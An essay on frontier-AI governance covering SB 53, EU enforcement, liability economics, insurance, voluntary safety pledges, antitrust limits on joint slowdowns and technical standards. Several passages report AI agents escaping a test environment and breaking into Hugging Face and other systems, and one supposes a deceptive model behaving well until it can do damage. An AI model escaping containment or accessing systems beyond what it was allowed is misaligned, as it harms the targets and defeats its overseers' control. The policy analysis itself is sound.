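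AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, agrees in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the act supports this criticism. The Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation under other laws, but SB 53 gives no official a new right to inspect a developer's models or records.

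Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks can also discourage them from making precise commitments. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had meant, and a company that expects such disputes has a reason to write its next framework more loosely.

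In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its failure to secure and monitor its tests had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

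Public nuisance and unfair competition are general legal claims that long predate SB 53, and they offer remedies that the act lacks. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no penalty under SB 53 can do. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled, and a million violations would come to $2.5 billion. The act's duties are expressly in addition to those under other laws, so a developer that complies with it can still face a suit of this kind.

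California has also begun to build its capacity to check AI developers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require any developer to have an audit. Days later he ordered faster implementation and raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Bonta's office plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Hiring technical staff could matter as much as passing more laws, because a prosecutor who cannot interpret a safety test will struggle to prove that a company ran it badly.

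The EU's record is shorter still, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026. The main weakness of EU enforcement so far may be a lack of information, because the Commission can make little use of its power to withdraw a model if it does not hear about the behaviour that would justify withdrawal. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers.

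### How liability changes a developer's choices

In most American accident cases, a victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The EU has extended its strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026.

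The American frontier AI laws add little to these rights. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits for violations of their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's act has no such bar, but only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, and only whistleblowers gain a clear right to sue. Victims of an AI accident would therefore rely mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

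The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and the probability of a disaster, p(x), falls as x rises. If the disaster would do harm H, society wants the company to minimise

x + p(x) × H.

A company that faces only liability will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(H, A),

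where q is the chance that victims sue successfully and A is the value of the company's assets. The term min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The two sums match only if victims always win and the company can pay for everything. Otherwise the company will usually spend too little.

One of the four considerations in Shavell's comparison is who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it. If companies know more than officials, liability works better because it lets the companies decide what precautions to take. AI developers know their own models best, which is why SB 53 lets them write their own frameworks. But their advantage is smaller for dangers that nobody has seen before, and a regulator can compare reports from several companies, while each company sees only its own.

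Companies' limited ability to pay damages and their chance of escaping suit both favor regulation over liability. Victims may not know what harmed them, the harm may be spread thinly over many people, or the company may have closed by the time the harm appears. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen, for example, the attack might leave no evidence of the model's role.

The last consideration is administrative cost. Courts spend money on a case only after something has gone wrong, whereas regulators must supervise everyone all the time. This strongly favours liability in most industries, but less so in frontier AI, because the thresholds leave only a small group of companies to supervise.

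In a companion paper of the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that liability and regulation often work best together. Officials cannot tell exactly how dangerous each company is, so a single standard will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to go beyond the standard, so officials can set it lower than they would without liability. For frontier AI, this extra incentive is weakest for the largest possible harms, because no company could pay for them.

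### A $500 million precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is twice its cost. If the developer has $20 billion in assets, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by at most 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million, so it declines to take the precaution.

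The company would need $500 billion in assets before liability alone made the precaution worthwhile. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning, it would need the whole $1 trillion. Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because shareholders can lose only what they invested in the company.

A fine can in principle do better, because a regulator can impose it for a missed precaution whether or not a disaster follows. Its effect depends on its size. The table assumes that a law requires the precaution, that the regulator always detects a breach and imposes the maximum fine, and that the company has an annual turnover of $40 billion.

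| What the company faces | What the precaution saves it | Does it pay $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The full harm to society | $1 billion | Yes |
| Liability, with victims certain to win | $20 million | No |
| Liability, with a one-in-two chance that they win | $10 million | No |
| A fine of $1 million | $1 million | No |
| A fine of $3 million | $3 million | No |
| A fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | Yes |

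The American fines are far too small to change this decision by themselves. California would have to find 500 separate violations before its penalties matched the cost of the precaution. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to change it if the company thinks the chance of paying is above about 42%. For a company with less than about $17 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would cost less than the precaution even if the company were certain to pay it.

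The sums leave out some other pressures to comply. A company that breaks the law may lose customers, staff or government contracts, and its directors may want to avoid appearing in court. Many useful precautions also cost far less than $500 million. A $1 million fine and bad publicity may be enough to make a company publish a report on time, but they are unlikely to make it cancel a product worth billions.

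### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way to hold AI developers liable for the risk of harms too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He also argues that when a system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger disaster the developer risked. The developer would then pay for that risk while still solvent.

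Suppose the fault in the example also creates a 5% chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million in harm, and the precaution would prevent both. Under ordinary liability, the developer's expected cost is $20 million for the disaster and $5 million for the accident. The developer still ignores the $980 billion of harm from the disaster that it could never pay for, which has an expected cost of $980 million. A court would have to award $19.6 billion in punitive damages ($980 million ÷ 0.05) for the smaller accident to charge the developer for that harm. The expected cost of the fault then rises to just over $1 billion, and the developer buys the precaution.

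The example works only because near misses are fairly common. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1%, the punitive award would have to be $98 billion, which the company could not pay. Even an award that took everything it had would bring the fault's expected cost to only about $220 million, and the developer would again decline. Some catastrophes may give no warning, because a system capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until it could do serious damage.

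Punitive damages for small accidents also reduce the risk of large ones only if the two share a cause. If a developer can cheaply prevent the small accidents without fixing the underlying fault, punitive damages will encourage it to do that. Weil recognises this problem and would reserve the largest awards for cases where precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Judges and juries would have to estimate both, in a field where experts disagree.

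American law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislatures could change that, but the constitutional limits are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 196 times the compensation. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, but Weil's proposal would punish a company largely for harm that might have happened to such people.

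The proposal is still valuable within these limits. An award of nine times a $100 million loss would be $900 million, far above any penalty under the American frontier laws. The prospect of such an award would give developers a reason to look for small failures early, but also a reason to hide them, so the proposal depends on the reporting duties that statutes impose.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments often require insurance for dangerous activities such as driving. Weil would require AI developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer that could not find an insurer could not release the model. Because insurers might have to pay claims, they would have reason to inspect developers, demand precautions and charge careless ones more. Developers would then pay for the risk of a remote and uncertain loss through yearly premiums.

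Insurance helps only up to the amount of the cover. An insurer that owes at most $20 billion has no more reason to care about the rest of a $1 trillion loss than a company with $20 billion in assets does. In the example, the cover would have to reach $500 billion before the precaution reduced the expected payout by as much as it cost. The insurance broker Aon estimated the capital of the world's reinsurers at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, and that capital must also cover hurricanes, earthquakes and other insured losses.

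The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress would have to decide how to handle any losses above the cap. A similar scheme for AI would secure money for victims of moderate accidents, but a cap would relieve developers of responsibility for the worst ones.

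Insurers have long records of fires and car crashes but none of AI catastrophes, so premiums might reflect guesswork more than a developer's actual precautions. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. If insurers refused to cover some models, a strict insurance requirement could work as a ban on them, and insurers would be making a decision that legislators had avoided.

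### Harm that no court can repair

Liability works only if there is a victim who can sue, a court that can hear the case and a defendant who can pay. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would remove all three, so a developer that thought only about money would expect to pay nothing for it, however large the legal damages. Smaller disasters could have a similar effect by destroying both the developer and its insurer, or by overwhelming the courts with claims.

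Even after a smaller disaster, victims may be unable to prove that a developer caused their harm. Suppose a terrorist makes a weapon using several AI models, some textbooks and an accomplice's laboratory training. The victims must show that one developer's carelessness made a difference, and the developer will answer that the terrorist would have succeeded without its model. It may also argue that the terrorist's deliberate act, not its product, caused the harm. A model's weights do not record why it gave a particular answer, and the conversation logs belong to the developer.

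Courts and legislatures can ease a victim's burden of proof. The EU's new product liability rules let a judge order a company to disclose evidence. They also let the judge presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a causal link is likely. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to recover damages from its makers in proportion to market share, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills. This approach suits AI less well because the drug was identical across makers, while AI models differ in their knowledge and safeguards.

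Foreseeability can also decide a case, because a negligent company is usually liable only for the kinds of harm it should have anticipated. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Huo reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A developer's risk assessments could support such a claim, since they show what the developer knew and when. Statutes that require these assessments therefore strengthen liability, though they may also tempt developers to describe risks more vaguely.

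An audit can help a developer limit its liability for AI harms under one of California's new audit laws, according to Mondaq. This rewards companies for letting an outsider check their work. Compliance with a technical standard can similarly serve as evidence of reasonable care. But if an auditor approves a company too easily, the company gains legal protection without becoming safer, and the people it harms have a weaker case.

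## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies can promise safety measures long before a legislature requires them. Seven American developers made joint promises to the White House in July 2023, about two and a half years before SB 53 took effect. Most leading developers have since promised to test their models for severe risks, protect the models from theft and let outsiders check some of their work. The value of such a promise depends on what the company would lose by withdrawing or breaking it.

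### The case for promises

The clearest advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the White House obtained its first pledges from AI companies four months later. A company acting alone can move even faster, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Voluntary commitments also let developers use what they know about their own models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours letting companies design their own controls and having independent auditors examine them, because this could reveal mistakes before anyone is harmed. It also prefers to let companies choose their auditors without government licensing, which it regards as a common way for regulation to go wrong.

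Companies can promise more than lawmakers are willing to require. New York's governor removed a ban on releasing dangerous models from the RAISE Act, but in 2024 sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

Companies can also easily revise voluntary commitments if, for example, a new experiment shows that a danger threshold is too high. They can try different safeguards and copy the ones that work. Legislators can later make the best practices compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks.

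### A model of pledges and penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to compare pledges with a penalty on everyone who takes risks. In the model, two developers race for a large prize, such as dominance of an AI market. Each can take safety precautions or skip them. Precautions take time and money, so a developer that skips them will beat one that takes them. But skipping them also risks a disaster that would wipe out everything the risk-taker has gained.

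The two developers share a market benefit b in each round, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed s without that cost. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer suffers a disaster with probability p. The table shows a developer's average payoff per round, using the paper's values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000) and a 60% risk of disaster.

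| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51.0 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | (1−p)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) = 61.0 | (1−p)(sB/2W + b/2) = 30.8 |

Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each earns 30.8, compared with 51 if both are safe.

This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Han and colleagues calculate which strategies spread through a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. When p is below 1 − 1/s, or 33% with these values, both developers earn more if both skip precautions. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, safe development spreads by itself. Between these two thresholds, both would earn more if both took precautions, but unsafe development spreads.

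A penalty on all unsafe development can solve the problem when risk is in the middle range. At low risk, however, an effective penalty suppresses fast development that would have left both companies better off. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only dangerous races, but it would need to know the risk in advance. Early in a technology's life, nobody has the data to estimate that risk, and by the time they do, the technology may be too widespread to control.

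Under the alternative, the two developers can agree before the race starts that they will act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer then breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution can impose a penalty that slows it down. A developer that openly refuses to agree is not penalized.

At low risk, most developers openly refuse to pledge, so useful innovation continues. Through much of the middle range, the most successful developers pledge, keep their pledge and punish a partner that cheats. They also skip precautions when a rival refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage. At a 60% risk, two developers that keep a pledge earn 51 each, while one that refuses earns 30.8. Pledges therefore work better than blanket penalties when risk is low and penalties are strong, and when risk is intermediate and punishing a rival greatly reduces the punisher's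 own earnings. If penalties are too weak, some developers pledge and then cheat.

The model supports voluntary commitments that companies are free to refuse but are penalized for breaking. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce these commitments, which makes them more like contracts than public announcements. The model also assumes that a company can tell when its partner has cheated it.

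The model's treatment of harm is a more serious limitation for catastrophic risk. It assumes that the risk-taker loses its winnings in a disaster but that outsiders lose nothing. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each per round and two safe ones earn 51, so skipping precautions counts as the better outcome in the model. That conclusion would reverse if the disaster also caused outsiders losses slightly larger than the prize. A global catastrophe would harm them by far more than any prize is worth, so society could want precautions at levels of risk where the model would call for no regulation.

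### The 2023 pledges and the companies' record

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a fact sheet from July 2023, names the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to test models with "red teams", who try to make a model misbehave
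- to share information about dangers with governments and one another
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to publish what their models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society
- to apply AI to major social problems.

The promises covered only models more powerful than those already available. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance.

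Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights, and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

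The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it signed about a year after the first group.

Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models. The promise on AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no such models automatically received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

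Scores were much lower on several promises that matter for catastrophic risk. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, and only those two had tested for every type of risk the pledge listed. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%.

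The scores show that outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised, but a low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Apart from promising public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

The scores also cannot measure how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. These six include the largest developers, which might have tested their models even without the pledges. In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some signatories would say they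 still stood by the pledges. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made narrower but stronger promises, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of severe risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

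*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as a way for developers to commit to safeguards in advance. For example, a developer might promise stronger security and stricter filters if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Deciding beforehand matters because, once a product is finished, pressure to sell it gives the company a reason to interpret a bad result too favorably.

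In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, so the other eight had published nothing that METR counted, even after the deadline. Some of the twelve had done little more than meet the formal requirement. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to models it was not yet developing.

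Chinese developers have made similar but vaguer promises. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, agreed to test their models before and after release. A July 2025 update extended the commitments to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results. California's statute does not require it to publish them unless it meets the law's thresholds, so a voluntary promise may be the only commitment that applies to a company below those thresholds.

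The best-known framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities, whatever its rivals did. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published goals for the company's safety work and regular reports on the risks from its models. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

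Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

Critics concluded that companies will keep a promise to pause only until pausing becomes expensive. *Transformer*, an AI newsletter, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm.

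Both readings are partly right. In the Han model, taking precautions only when a rival agrees to do the same is a winning strategy at intermediate risk, while unconditional restraint leaves a developer with a payoff of 0.6 per round. Anthropic's argument therefore makes sense for a single company in a race. But a conditional promise produces safety only if a rival accepts the condition. By 2026 several developers had made their restraint depend on what others do, so each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none has to stop. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

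Part of Anthropic's original policy went further than any American statute, but the company abandoned that part as competition intensified. This also weakens the claim that companies promise more than legislatures would require.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

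CNA (2026) reported that company representatives met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for the accord's four steps.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
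| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to oversee the process | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The controls must address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Several signatories had disclosed such incidents in the preceding months. The document adds that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations.

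This accord is easier to check than the 2023 pledges because it sets dates, such as 31 December for having an auditor. It also brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois will require them. Unlike the Illinois law, however, the accord's four steps do not require developers to publish a summary of each audit. They also do not define "robust" controls or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. A company could release a model despite a bad audit without violating any of the steps, provided that it eventually fixed the problems.

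AP found that the companies already took some of the measures or had promised them earlier. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. The Cato Institute views the accord much more favourably but also finds gaps. The accord does not bind new developers that have not signed it, and it gives smaller companies no say in rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard. It also leaves unclear what the government may do to a company that breaks its commitments, and Cato worries that officials could use this uncertainty to punish companies arbitrarily.

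### Who can punish a broken promise

Critics can cite a company's public commitments when they think it has broken them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its public commitments, and the model stayed on sale.

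Breaking a commitment harms a company's reputation only if outsiders learn of the breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make precise commitments suited to their role in the industry and publish evidence that outsiders can verify. They suggest, for example, a report six months after each commitment on what the company has done to fulfil it.

Investors' ability to sue gives companies a financial reason to describe their safety practices truthfully. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Under American securities law, investors can sue over materially false statements in listing documents, so inventing a safety procedure in them could be very expensive. But investors also lose money when a company delays a product, and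 they can sell their shares before a remote catastrophe occurs.

Staff have a different kind of power, because few people can build frontier models and rivals are eager to hire them. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, partly because colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his warning added to public alarm. But employees do not always press for caution. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

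A contract offers firmer protection than a public pledge. A bank or government department that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its own safety framework and could demand compensation if the developer did not. A pledge normally creates no such right, because nobody gives the company anything in exchange. However, customers are likely to bargain more over risks to themselves, such as leaked data, than over risks to the whole world.

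Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that aren't in a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims that matter to customers, including claims about privacy. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over claims about its users' privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Cato thinks the FTC could use the same power against companies that break the accord.

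That case also shows a limit, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim and must obtain an order before it can seek penalties for later violations. There are other obstacles to using this law for catastrophic risk. Courts often dismiss vague claims as mere advertising, and a promise of "robust" controls may be too vague to enforce. A company might also argue that no customer chose its chatbot because of its policy on biological weapons. The law covers only deception, so the FTC had little basis to act when Anthropic openly replaced its promise to pause. SB 53 has the same gap, because developers can revise their frameworks.

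### When a joint slowdown becomes a cartel

Han's model depends on rivals agreeing to be careful together, which may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Lawfare explains, courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output can be among them. A promise by several developers to delay their next models could look like an agreement to limit output, especially if it specified clearly when the pause would begin and end, which also makes a pause more credible.

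Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint pause by saying that competition forces everyone to cut corners.

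On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, coordinate the pace of development and seek international cooperation. He also asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law for certain conversations about safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

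Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, claiming that they had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the public statements of 12 September and a July statement on competitive pressure signed by senior employees of several developers. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to a collective decision.

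The suit may fail, since executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing on what each will do. But it shows why companies would hesitate, because winning plaintiffs in American competition cases receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

Officials were skeptical of the request for a waiver. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new rivals, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company was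 already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. Nevertheless, by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Whether antitrust law restricts AI companies' collaboration on safety depends largely on what they want to discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, developers could probably tell one another how a model escaped a test environment or how to detect a dangerous capability. The statement does not settle whether they may agree on release dates or limits on capability, which a joint slowdown would require. Jonathan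 Kanter, who led the department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption, and the division's current head offered to meet any developer with concerns.

These assurances are useful, but they do not bind private plaintiffs or a future administration. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing statutes protect such agreements only partly, so companies might need government help or new legislation. One of those statutes, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, can reduce damages and keep joint research projects from being automatically ruled illegal, but it does not generally authorise competitors to restrict what they sell.

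Companies can lower the antitrust risk of cooperating by the way they design their agreements. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that developers had harmed their own case by making the slowdown the goal, when they could have agreed on joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition. He relies on a doctrine that permits restrictions needed to make a legitimate collaboration work. That argument is plausible for a shared test that every company must run before release, but harder to apply to a fixed six-month delay.

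Common standards are risky if companies treat them as a ceiling. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to make their emissions controls better than the law required. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly and develop safety standards, so they would be wise to leave every company free to exceed them.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was sufficient or agencies needed to issue clearer guidance. Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by requiring the same precautions or delay from every developer, because companies would then not need to agree on them with their rivals.

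## Technical standards

Competitors have openly written technical standards together for more than a century, whereas companies that privately agree to delay their models risk an antitrust suit. A standard binds nobody by itself, but it is useful because it can describe a precaution exactly enough for a law, a contract or a court to hold a developer to it. The main AI standards so far describe how a company should manage risk, but none sets a level of danger at which a frontier model fails.

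### How committees write standards

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the US and China, and they appoint the experts who write the drafts. After a member proposes a standard, a working group prepares a text and revises it in response to comments. The members then vote, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. ISO estimates that the process usually takes about three years. ISO does not pay the experts, so most come from organisations that can spare staff for years of meetings.

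The EU has a separate process for standards that support its laws. The European Commission described it in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of three recognised private bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards. Commission officials observe its meetings but cannot vote and do not draft standards. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. After the committee finishes, the Commission decides whether the standard satisfies the law.

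The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, writes its own documents. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after workshops and rounds of public comment, and did not need approval from a committee of national standards bodies.

### Managing risk and passing a test

A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself, while a performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also consider a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can then certify the company, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that the company has a working system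 for managing risk, but not that any particular model is safe, because the company decides how much risk to accept.

The NIST framework is looser still, grouping its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and offering no certification. A supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, adds more than 200 suggested actions. One is to plan how to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", but the developer decides what is unacceptable.

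A standard can instead limit how the product itself performs, as American car-safety rules do. They set a maximum head-injury score for a dummy in a crash test, and a car that exceeds it fails, however well its maker manages risk.

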